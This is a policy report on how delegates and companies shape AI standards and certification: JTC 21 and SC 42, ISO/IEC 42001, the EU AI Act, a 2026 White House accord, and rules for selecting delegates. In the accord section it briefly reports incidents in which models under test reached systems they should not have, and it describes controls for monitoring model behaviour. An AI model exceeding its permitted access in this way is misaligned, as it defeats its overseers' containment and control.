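Companies may have more influence through the texts that JTC 21 takes over from SC 42. Hallensleben's dashboard showed that more than a third of the European standards under development were highly or very highly similar to ISO and IEC texts. The dashboard named editors for seven of the international standards, and six of the seven were corporate representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. An editor cannot decide alone, but the text a committee starts from usually shapes the result. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant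 in the work, said that companies also offer their internal policies as input, since a standard close to those policies is easier for them to follow.

The same expert from both committees also blamed industry lobbying for the fact that ISO and IEC texts on AI often contain recommendations where the EU needs requirements. The EU needs them because a company can only show that it complies with the law if the standard says what it must do. Lobbying may be part of the reason, but committees writing for countries with very different laws also have their own reasons to prefer recommendations. Separating the two causes would require records of who objected to which clause.

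Outsiders can document the Commission's influence more easily than any company's. In February 2025, its review of all the drafts found problems with their level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the Commission had since reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and identified improvements needed before it could support the AI Act, and that the drafting team had begun a comprehensive rewrite.

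ETUC's newsletter also shows how much depends on who volunteers. The group writing the standard on datasets was still asking for contributions. The risk-management group had set aside material for a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to it in 2026. A reader of the main standard alone would miss that material. The risk-management group was also dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. A researcher with the names and employers of those who made the requests could test whether company experts got more of what they asked for.

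### The push to finish overdue drafts

JTC 21's work was already late. Some interviewees suspected, without offering direct proof, that large companies welcomed the delay because they preferred to work through ISO. Commission officials told the Copenhagen meeting that the main cause was a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations could be true, since companies employ many of the people with that expertise and decide how much time they can spend on standards.

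In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the rules on high-risk systems only once standards and other support were available. Under that proposal, a slow committee would also postpone the legal duties, so anyone who disliked the law had more to gain from delay.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had by then moved to speed up the work, partly by giving overdue drafts to small drafting groups. Commission officials supported the boards' decisions in Copenhagen, and the new timetable set strict deadlines for dealing with comments. A small group can produce a consistent text much faster than a working group with dozens of members. But it gives each member more influence over the wording, and an expert with limited time has fewer chances to object.

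The selection of these drafters therefore matters more than who sits on the full committee. Outsiders cannot learn whom the boards chose from the Commission's support for the boards or from the questionnaire figures, and JTC 21's platform would list the drafters only by national body. If the boards picked people who were already active, they will have favoured those whose employers pay for the time. The code of conduct would allow the drafters' names and employers to be published if the drafters consent.

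## What does delegate selection mean for certifying AI systems?

Certification is a check by an outside body that ends in a certificate. It gives a committee's wording practical force, because customers and regulators may rely on the certificate without reading the standard behind it. The people who wrote the standard therefore help decide what the certificate means, and sometimes who may issue it.

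### From standard to certificate

If employers want some assurance about software that ranks job applicants, the company that makes it would probably look to ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the standard contains requirements for setting up, running and continually improving a management system in any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services.

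The company writes an AI policy, assesses its risks and considers how its software could affect people. An annex lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data quality and how staff report concerns, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. It then hires a certification body, because ISO does not issue certificates. Auditors read the company's documents and check whether staff follow them. If they find a serious failing, the company must correct it before receiving a certificate. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks.

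The auditors examine procedures because SC 42 wrote a standard about procedures. They would check that the company has a way to look for bias against older applicants, but the standard sets no limit on that bias. Each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies can hold the same certificate and accept very different levels of bias. A developer of a highly capable model could also be certified without any outsider testing whether the model could help with a serious cyberattack.

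SC 42 had a reasonable case for this approach. The standard has to suit a hospital that buys an AI system as well as a company that trains one, and no single test would fit both. Auditors who look at a whole organisation can also find problems that a product test would miss, such as staff using a new model internally before anyone has reviewed its safety.

SC 42 also helped decide who may audit. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general ISO/IEC standard for bodies that certify management systems. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, use such standards to check the certifiers. If a committee requires deep technical skill, few auditors will qualify and certificates will cost more, but if it requires little, someone who has mostly audited office procedures could certify an AI developer.

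Like AI developers, consulting and auditing firms have an interest in that choice, because they can earn money from advising on a standard or checking compliance with it. KPMG was an invitee on India's AI committee in 2024, and an Accenture employee is secretary of the American committee. No public record links either firm to a particular clause.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) found that firms lack clarity about whom to hire to check their compliance with a growing number of rules and standards. It recommends certification as a way to connect the different regimes. Google's charitable arm paid for the report. One of the report's four authors works for Armilla AI, which sells AI assessments and insurance, and the advisory group included two Microsoft employees and an ANSI vice-president. The finding is plausible, but several of these people work for organisations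 with a stake in how certification develops.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

For most high-risk uses under the AI Act, including recruitment and education, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies, without an outside certifier. National authorities can investigate later. The maker of the recruitment software would therefore need no certificate to sell it in the EU.

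Some systems must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products under EU law. A provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as remote facial recognition, can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment required by that law.

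Delays in JTC 21 therefore affect companies differently. A recruitment company can still assess itself without a harmonised standard, though it has to work out what the Act's general requirements mean. A facial recognition company cannot assess itself if no standard is ready when the rules apply.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act set most high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking these rules to the availability of standards, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and do not require a certificate. The AI Office directly supervises the developers of these models.

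Committees can influence who does the testing in Europe too. A notified body that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to satisfy the AI Act's requirements on competence and independence. The European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers conformity assessment under Article 43 as well as the technical requirements for high-risk systems.

Self-assessment makes the wording of a standard more important, because no auditor checks how a company interprets it and the company benefits from a generous reading. The European Commission will use a checklist to review the finished standards, whose requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and whose tests should be reproducible. If the standards fail, the Commission says it will reconsider writing common specifications. In early 2026 it had no plans to write them, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps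 left by JTC 21's delays. Common specifications would bypass the national delegates, so the delegates have a reason to write standards the Commission can accept.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that covers matters such as design, testing, data, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The European Commission assessed whether the existing standard ISO/IEC 42001 would meet this requirement. It concluded that the standard and the Act had "foundational differences" in their understanding of risk and in the overall objective of their management systems.

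The first difference is the definition of risk. ISO's common template for management standards defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. If the recruitment software disadvantages older applicants, a company using the ISO definition could treat this mainly as a threat to its reputation and weigh it against sales, whereas under the Act the risk is the harm to the applicants.

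The contrast is less stark in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society. But organisations decide how much weight to give those effects as they pursue their own objectives. Article 17 has the narrower aim of ensuring that the provider complies with the law.

Most of the mismatch seems to come from a difference in purpose. ISO published the standard in December 2023, before the Act was final, and wrote it for organisations around the world. According to the blogger adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the two were not fully aligned. SC 42's experts also had limited freedom over the definition, because ISO uses the same template for its standards on quality, environmental management and information security.

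Delegate selection may still have played a part, since SC 42's experts reportedly left the definition unchallenged until JTC 21 examined it. More delegates with a background in consumer protection or fundamental rights might have questioned the definition sooner, even if ISO's template had prevented them from changing it.

The ISO standard remains in use unchanged, but the Commission refused to give it legal weight under Article 17, and JTC 21 wrote another standard, EN 18286. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) includes an annex that matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The law firm CMS concludes in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that most organisations can adapt their existing systems rather than rebuild them. SC 42's choices will thus continue to shape how many companies comply with the Act.

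The public enquiry on the draft of EN 18286 ended on 22 January 2026, and the standard was published later that year. Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software, wrote in an updated guide that the Official Journal had not yet cited the standard. Until it does, following the standard brings no presumption of conformity.

A government that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 into its own law without a similar review would also adopt ISO's concept of risk. Its only chance to object may have been through the experts and votes it contributed to SC 42.

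### Who writes the rules for the White House accord?

The United States has taken a different approach. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and should prevent them from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls operate. Third, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

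The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the meeting resulted in a commitment that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have "minimum internal standards" for the controls. The companies will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

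The companies appear to be drafting the standards themselves. Mascellino reports that they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the word "internal" suggests that each will also set its own minimum. No report names a standards body or government agency as the author. President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

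National delegates therefore have no role, and most of the safeguards that come with them are missing. In a mirror committee, other companies, academics and officials can at least oppose a company's proposal. Here the companies write the requirements and choose the auditor. The deadline for hiring that auditor is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor could advise on the rules it is supposed to check.

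The reported terms do not specify what qualifications an auditor needs, which ISO/IEC 42006 at least addresses. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the terms also set no deadline for auditors to finish. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no announced means of enforcement.

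The table compares the three schemes.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the check cover? | An organisation's procedures | The AI system and its provider's quality management | A company's controls on its models |
| Who writes the requirements? | SC 42 | EU legislators, with details from JTC 21 | Apparently the six companies |
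| Who checks? | A certification body | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee |
| Who decides who may check? | Accreditation bodies, using standards such as ISO/IEC 42006 | National authorities | The company that hires the auditor |
| What happens after a failure? | No certificate | The provider may not sell the system in the EU | No announced penalty |

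The accord does have advantages. Its controls cover hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats, which are closer to the dangers of the most capable models than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. The companies are also moving within months, while an ISO project can take three years or more. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI know the problems at first hand, having all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems they should not have. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start, and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

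The government's view of suitable controls may come too late to shape the first version. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported on 15 October that the task force had 120 days to answer questions about how to handle AI, which end in mid-February 2027. It has asked the President's science advisers for a report covering model control and accountability. The companies' minimum standards are due about two weeks before the 120 days end.

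Federal testers can check AI models without relying on an auditor chosen by the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But the public cannot compare CAISI's tests with the auditors' work. In August the White House said it would not publish its framework for vetting frontier models (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), and only selected companies know the details.

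### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a new International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or AI systems. It would assess whether each country's government holds its AI developers to international minimum standards. Other countries would enforce this by banning imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified countries.

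Trager and colleagues borrowed features from several organisations, including ICAO, which audits how well states supervise aviation safety and leaves those states to inspect airlines. Much of the pressure to supervise well comes from national governments. The US aviation regulator, for example, rates other countries' safety oversight, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add new services to the United States.

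If an international body certified countries, it would not have to inspect every developer or guard their secrets. Someone would still have to write the minimum standards, and the trade penalties would make it more important who does. Codex became more contentious after WTO rules gave its standards weight in trade disputes. An AI organisation whose standards could close off export markets would probably attract large delegations and hard bargaining from the start, especially from the countries with leading developers.

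The proposal has practical weaknesses too. An airport can refuse an aircraft, but a customs officer can't easily tell whether a company used an uncertified AI system to design a chair. A poor country with no advanced AI developers might fail certification because it lacks a regulator, and then lose trade over a risk it does not pose.

### Fort's three models for AI safety institutes

Governments could also use their own AI testers to write standards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first institutes, in the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. They test advanced AI systems and work on standards.

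In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compares three ways for institutes to take part in standard-setting and rates each for responsiveness (how fast standards can be written and revised), legitimacy (whether enough countries and interests take part) and expertise.

| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
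|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes or similar bodies of the 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42's members, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

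Fort argues that a small group of similar countries can agree quickly, but that China and others may not accept the result. SC 42 includes many more countries, but its members are general standards bodies that mostly lack deep knowledge of AI. Its membership grew from 39 P-members in August 2024, when Fort counted them, to 49 in its 2025 plan. By her criteria, this growth should make its standards more legitimate but probably slower to agree on.

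The ratings are Fort's judgement, not measurements, and some don't fit her discussion well. She writes that the small group's exclusivity might "slightly" reduce its legitimacy, but the table rates its legitimacy as low. She also suggests interpretability as a topic for SC 42, although she reports that NIST thought it needed more scientific groundwork before standardisation.

In SC 42, an institute would have to advise its national body or persuade it to nominate one of the institute's experts, whereas in the smaller groups the institute itself would represent the country. Governments would then choose the drafters when they hired the institute's staff. Companies would lose their direct route into the delegation, but so would consumer groups and academics.

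Fort suggests that the small group could later submit its standards to SC 42. If SC 42 used the adoption procedure for finished texts, those standards would gain the legitimacy of SC 42's wide membership with little input from most members.

Institutes also depend on the companies they test. They need access to unreleased models, and in the United States they get it through agreements with the developers. Araujo and colleagues note that the institutes' close relationship with industry has been productive but might affect their impartiality. Governments can redirect institutes as well. Axios reports that CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan.

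The closest thing to Fort's small group is an international network of the EU and nine countries, including Kenya, which first met in November 2024. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare ways of testing models, but it has no power to adopt standards. Their methods could still end up in standards, so it is worth watching who is chosen to develop those methods.

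### What carries over from food and aviation

Food regulators can check one another's measurements because a laboratory in any country can buy pork and measure the ractopamine in it. The result of an AI test depends much more on how the testers work, including how long they spend, what tools they give the model and whether the developer has switched off the model's safeguards. A model may pass a test for dangerous abilities because it lacks them or because the testers did not try hard enough to find them. A pass mark therefore settles very little unless the committee also specifies the test conditions.

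ICAO's environmental committee narrowed the options for the CO2 standard years before the final vote by deciding which technology to consider, and manufacturers supplied most of the data. Developers of frontier models have a similar advantage, because few other organisations have the models, computing power and staff to design demanding tests. Excluding company experts from AI committees would therefore remove more knowledge than excluding them from many Codex committees, where universities and public laboratories can do much of the same work.

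Codex also separates scientific assessment from negotiation and leaves the assessment to JECFA. AI standards have no permanent equivalent of JECFA, though safety institutes could fill part of that role if they had secure access to models.

The lessons about voting apply less well to AI. One vote per state gave small countries real influence in Codex, partly because almost every country produces or imports food. Most countries will use frontier models without hosting a developer. Their delegates will be able to vote against a weak AI standard but will struggle to propose a better test.

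AI also changes faster than aircraft. ICAO's first CO2 standard took six years to negotiate and was about a decade behind the best technology, which made it weak but still usable. A test for dangerous abilities could be out of date before a committee published it. Procedural requirements last longer, which helps explain why committees prefer them, but they show less about the model. One compromise is to keep the procedures in a standard and let a small expert group update the tests. That group would hold much of the power to decide who passes, so its members' employers should be disclosed. Appointing independent experts to it would achieve little unless developers also had to let them test the models.

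## Which selection rules have been tried, and did they work?

Governments and standards bodies have tried several ways to stop one interest from dominating a committee. They have reserved seats for different groups, barred an industry from delegations, limited who may vote and paid for weaker groups to take part. The EU now plans to make standards bodies publish who took part in writing each standard.

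### Reserved seats: ISO 26000

ISO 26000 gives organisations guidance on social responsibility, including human rights, labour practices, consumer issues and the environment. An ordinary ISO committee has many company engineers and few trade unionists, so it would have had little standing to write about labour rights. ISO therefore gave the working group that drafted the standard its own nomination rule.

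Each national body could nominate up to six experts, one for each category: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and "service, support, research and others", which included consultants and academics. The national bodies of Brazil and Sweden jointly led the group so that a developing and a developed country shared control of the agenda.

On paper, labour, consumers and non-governmental organisations had half the places, compared with about 1% for civil society groups in the Codex committees on nutrition and labelling. About 450 experts took part, from 99 countries and 42 liaison organisations. The countries alone had 594 places, six each, so about a quarter or more stayed empty. A quota can reserve a place for a consumer expert, but the place may stay empty if the country has no consumer organisation or nobody pays for the expert's travel.

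The published text has a full chapter on labour practices, but reserved seats may not be the reason. In 2005 ISO signed an agreement with the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, to keep the standard consistent with the agency's conventions. Even a group with few trade unionists would have had to respect those conventions.

Before the group first met, ISO had also decided that the document would be guidance and not a basis for certification. The experts could debate what a responsible company should do, but not write requirements for an auditor to check. This probably made it easier for companies to accept the text.

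ISO published the standard in November 2010, after 66 national bodies voted for it, five voted against and 11 abstained. The United States and India were among those against. The group took more than five and a half years, well over the current limit for an ordinary ISO project. Critics could fairly conclude that such a large and varied group is too slow for AI, but much of the delay may have come from the subject, since social responsibility covers almost everything an organisation does. A balanced group working on one method for testing AI models would have less to argue about.

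Quotas also cause disputes about which groups they should cover. In May 2026 the German employers' confederation (BDA) complained in *Enhancing employer participation in European standardisation* that current EU law explicitly mentions only the workers' side, and it wanted the law to include employers as representatives of the public interest. Employers already reach standards committees through their companies, which weakens the case for also giving them a protected place. But a company's engineers may know little about employment, so the confederation has a point when a standard covers software that ranks job applicants.

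### Keeping an industry out: the tobacco convention

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty with more than 180 parties, goes much further. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their health policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The parties adopted guidelines on how to do this in 2008, after cigarette companies had worked for decades to weaken health rules.

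Under the guidelines, governments should not nominate delegates to the treaty's conferences or subsidiary bodies who work for the tobacco industry or for any entity that furthers its interests. This wording is broad enough to cover the industry's consultants and lawyers as well as cigarette companies' own staff. A separate recommendation extends the rule to state-owned tobacco companies.

Governments follow the guidelines inconsistently, partly because they are only recommendations and each government judges its own delegates. China's delegations have included officials of the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, which also runs the state cigarette company. In 2018 the parties adopted a decision on delegation transparency that encourages governments to confirm that they have followed the recommendations. A confirmation is useful if campaigners can check it against a list of delegates' names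 and employers, but it does little to expose a tobacco industry connection that the government has missed or chosen to ignore.

The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* scores governments partly on whether they let industry representatives join their delegations. The civil society groups that compile it campaign for stricter tobacco control. They rely on public information, so they are more likely to find an open breach than a hidden one.

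The industry also found other ways to reach delegations. In 2017 Reuters reported on internal documents from the cigarette company Philip Morris International. The documents described efforts to influence treaty conferences, partly by encouraging governments to send officials from ministries other than health. A trade official who already accepts the industry's case can argue it without breaking the guidelines. The company defended its contacts with governments as a normal part of business in a regulated industry.

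The exclusion rule still helps somewhat. A company that has to work through a ministry cannot sit in the delegation's private meetings, where it would learn which compromise the government would accept. It also has to win over at least one official, who answers to a minister.

Applying the same rule to AI committees would be much harder. The guidelines rest on the principle that the tobacco industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. AI developers' interests sometimes conflict with safety and sometimes coincide with it, and developers hold much of the knowledge the committees need. Cigarette makers are also easier to identify than members of the "AI industry", which might include a chipmaker, a bank that trains its own models and a consultant who advises them.

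A government could use a narrower version that lets company experts explain how a test works but excludes them from the delegation when it decides what score a model must reach. The experts would probably still influence that decision by describing the options, but an official would have to make it.

### Reserving votes for national bodies: Regulation 2022/2480

The EU restricted votes instead of seats. The problem was mainly at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which writes harmonised standards alongside CEN and CENELEC. Companies can join ETSI directly, and in many of its decisions their votes depend on their size. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes than the bodies representing entire countries.

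The Council and Parliament reached a political agreement on 12 October 2022 aimed at improving the governance and integrity of the European standardisation system, according to EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022). Parliament adopted its position that November (European Parliament's *Decisions of European standardisation organisations* (2022)), and the agreement became Regulation (EU) 2022/2480.

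The regulation covers standards that the Commission has requested. Only representatives of national standards bodies may now take three kinds of decision about them:

- whether to accept or refuse a request, and how to carry it out;
- whether to start a new project that the request needs;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard or other document.

Companies can still propose projects, write drafts and argue in ETSI's technical groups, but they lost their direct say over whether a text enters or leaves the process. ETSI already put formal European standards to a vote of national bodies, so the change mattered more for other types of document and for decisions on whether to take up a request.

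Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies, rejected some people's fear that the rule would look like a trade barrier to foreign companies. In its *Feedback on the revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012 & the Standardisation Strategy*, it argued that the three European bodies have a regional mission and are not international standards bodies under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. It added that the EU still gives priority to international standards, for example through agreements linking CEN to ISO and CENELEC to IEC. Eurosmart's members sell into the European market and would have had reason to object if they had expected to lose from the rule.

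A more serious weakness is that the regulation lets national bodies choose the national representatives. The same companies sit on the mirror committees that instruct those representatives. A company that used to cast its own weighted vote in ETSI can try to influence several national votes instead. This takes more work but would be harder for outsiders to trace.

The regulation changed little for AI. JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC, where companies never had votes of their own. The complaints about JTC 21 concern the working groups, where experts write the text, and the regulation does not govern who speaks there.

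### Paying for weaker voices

The EU also funds groups that could not otherwise afford to follow standards work. Regulation 1025/2012, the basic law on European standardisation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024), requires CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to encourage and facilitate participation by small businesses, consumers, and environmental and social groups. The Commission may give grants to European organisations that represent these groups, provided they are non-profit and have the support of members in at least two-thirds of EU countries.

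The Codex Trust Fund at first paid mainly for individual delegates to travel, but the four recipients of EU funding are permanent organisations: ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS. An ANEC expert can therefore follow a draft for several years and pass what they know to a successor.

The funding has given them a presence in JTC 21, but its effect on the wording of the standards is harder to establish. CEN reports to the Commission every year on matters such as the representation of small businesses, but it gathers much of its information through an online survey of the national bodies. A national body that has made little effort to recruit consumer groups is therefore, in effect, assessing itself.

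The grants do little to support participation in national committees, which decide how each country votes. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC asked for civil society organisations to have free access to standards work in every country and for governments to remove barriers for people with disabilities. It also asked each country to designate its own stakeholder organisations and give them adequate public funding. These requests suggest that a consumer group may still have to pay to sit on the committee that decides its country's vote, even though its European federation receives a grant.

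Governments have begun to compare their practices. The European Commission describes a peer review in which member states and their national standards bodies exchange ideas on how to involve small businesses, civil society and users. Another group the Commission set up mapped participation in international standardisation and recommended ways to increase it, but neither exercise gives anyone a seat or a vote. The group's report concentrates on CEN, CENELEC, ISO and IEC because the grant-funded organisations have experience there.

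The grants may also compete with other spending. In October 2026, the Commission proposed making standards that support EU law free to read, in line with recent court rulings. Free access will cost parts of the system money. SBS and two other small-business associations asked that free access not reduce support for their experts, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

They also worried that the proposal could limit their role to standards the Commission requests. That would matter for AI because JTC 21 adopts many texts from SC 42, and small-business experts might join only after others had shaped those texts.

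The three associations criticised the Commission's proposal publicly even though they rely on its grants. They published their criticism two days after the Commission announced the proposal, and SBS's president spoke in support of the criticism under their own name. Dependence on grants might still make an organisation a weaker check on standards that the Commission orders, by leading it to soften or avoid some criticism without outsiders knowing. Longer grants would reduce that risk, since the organisation would not have to apply for money while it was arguing with the funder.

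### Publishing who took part: the 2026 proposal

EU law already requires standards bodies to report on participation, but in general terms. According to the European Commission, its request for AI standards obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small businesses and "societal stakeholders" to take part effectively. Yet the Commission held no documents on who employed the experts in their committee, JTC 21, so the reports can evidently omit this information.

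The revision of Regulation 1025/2012 offers a chance to close that gap. The Commission evaluated the law in July 2025, consulted the public that autumn and planned its proposal for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a hearing summary from the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) dates the announcement to 6 October.

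The most relevant rule would require standards organisations to publish a list of all the stakeholders that take part in developing each standard or other standardisation document. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an account from a Greek organisation for open technologies, reports that this would apply to CEN, CENELEC, ETSI and any other body that the Commission designates for this work.

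A list of the experts who worked on each standard would be more useful than one list for the whole committee, because many of JTC 21's experts never work on a given text. Readers could compare the people who worked on cybersecurity with those who worked on risk management, and see where consumer groups were missing.

An entry that lists only a person's national body would repeat what JTC 21's internal platform already shows. Adding the person's employer would reveal when a company has staff in several delegations. Consultants would still appear under their consulting firms, though, unless the rules also required their clients' names.

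The proposal would also strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure the effective participation of small businesses, civil society, academia and public authorities, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The duty on national bodies matters because they choose the experts and run the mirror committees. But "effective participation" is hard to enforce. A national body could meet the duty by inviting a consumer group that lacks the staff to attend, so regulators would need figures for attendance and comments as well as invitations.

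Codex and some national AI committees already publish lists of who takes part. Experts have a right to privacy, and they may speak more freely if outsiders don't know who they are. Publishing names might also expose some of them to lobbyists. These concerns are better reasons to keep remarks in meetings anonymous than to keep membership secret.

Other parts of the proposal could reduce the overall influence of national delegates. The Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, accept more specifications from outside bodies, and let companies use interim documents to support a claim that they comply with the law. Common specifications would remain as a fallback.

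The revision opens standard-setting most widely to designated bodies, organisations outside the official system that the Commission could ask to write standards. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. Many important software standards already come from outside the official system, and some of the organisations that write them work in public, unlike JTC 21. But these organisations often admit companies or individuals directly, so if the Commission asked one of them to write a test for AI models, no mirror committee would choose the experts or settle a national position. The duty to publish participants would be one of the few remaining safeguards.

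The small-business associations want the Commission to use designated bodies and common specifications only as a last resort, because wider use could fragment the system. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer body ANEC accepts that timely delivery is important but warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It also wants a permanent group of specialists inside the Commission to assess standards, and clearer requests from the Commission at the start. Clearer requests would leave committees fewer political choices, so it would matter less who sits on them.

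The proposal also includes stronger EU coordination in international standardisation. If EU countries agreed their positions before SC 42 meetings, they could support one another's comments and vote together, much as European states prepare jointly for ICAO's environmental committee. A small national body would gain allies and expert advice, but it would have less room to follow its own mirror committee if that committee disagreed with the other EU countries.

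Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and may change it, so any duty to publish lists will probably come too late for the first AI Act standards. Meanwhile, the European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to use its existing powers to obtain more openness.

### What would each rule catch in an AI committee?

Suppose a working group is deciding how hard testers must try to make a model reveal dangerous abilities. A large developer has one employee in each of four national delegations and pays a consultant whom a fifth country has nominated as an independent expert. All five favour a short test with few tools. The developer pays all five, but the convenor sees experts from five countries who agree.

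Reserved seats on the ISO 26000 model would not reduce the developer's presence, because they would limit it to one industry place per country and it has only one in each. The consultant would enter through the category for services and research. Every delegation could look balanced while the developer had five experts in the group. The rule would work better if it also capped the number of experts from one employer across the whole group, but the convenor would need to know who employs each expert.

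A tobacco-style exclusion would remove the four employees. Its wording would also cover the consultant, but the consultant would leave only if the nominating country knew about the fees. The group might lose the people who best understood how the developer's models behave, and a small government with no testers of its own could then find it harder to judge the proposal.

The table sets out what each rule would do about the two problems.

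| Rule | Four employees in four delegations | Consultant with an undisclosed client |
|---|---|---|
| Seats by category | Not caught, unless a cap covers the whole group | Not caught; counts as a service or research expert |
| Exclusion of industry | Caught, if governments obey | Caught only if the client is known |
| Votes reserved for national bodies | Can still speak and draft, but the company must win over each national committee | Same |
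| Grants for weaker groups | Not caught, but opponents are more likely to be present | Not caught, but opponents may question the argument |
| Published list of participants | Caught if the list gives employers | Caught only if the list gives clients |

Reserving votes for national bodies would do nothing while the group was writing the test. It would help later, if a national committee noticed that the method was too weak and voted against it. Grants might work better at the drafting stage. A funded expert from a consumer group or university who knew how to test models could propose a longer test and explain why a short one misses things. The five allies would still outnumber that expert unless the convenor knew to count them as one interest.

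The convenor could use declarations of interest to learn each expert's employer, anyone else who pays for their time on the standard, and any client with a direct stake in the result. The standards body would publish the declarations for each working group and update them when people changed jobs. The convenor could then give a university expert's objection its proper weight.

Some consultants would object that their contracts forbid naming clients. The group could let such a consultant submit written comments but not draft or lead the work, which would let the consultant honor the contract without hiding the client's influence on the final wording. New Zealand already requires disclosure from its Codex advisers.

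False or incomplete declarations would remain a problem, since standards bodies have few investigators. Publishing the declarations helps because rivals, journalists and former colleagues can spot omissions that a secretariat would miss. Penalties would also help, such as removing the expert and barring their reappointment for a year, as ISO and IEC already do with inactive experts.
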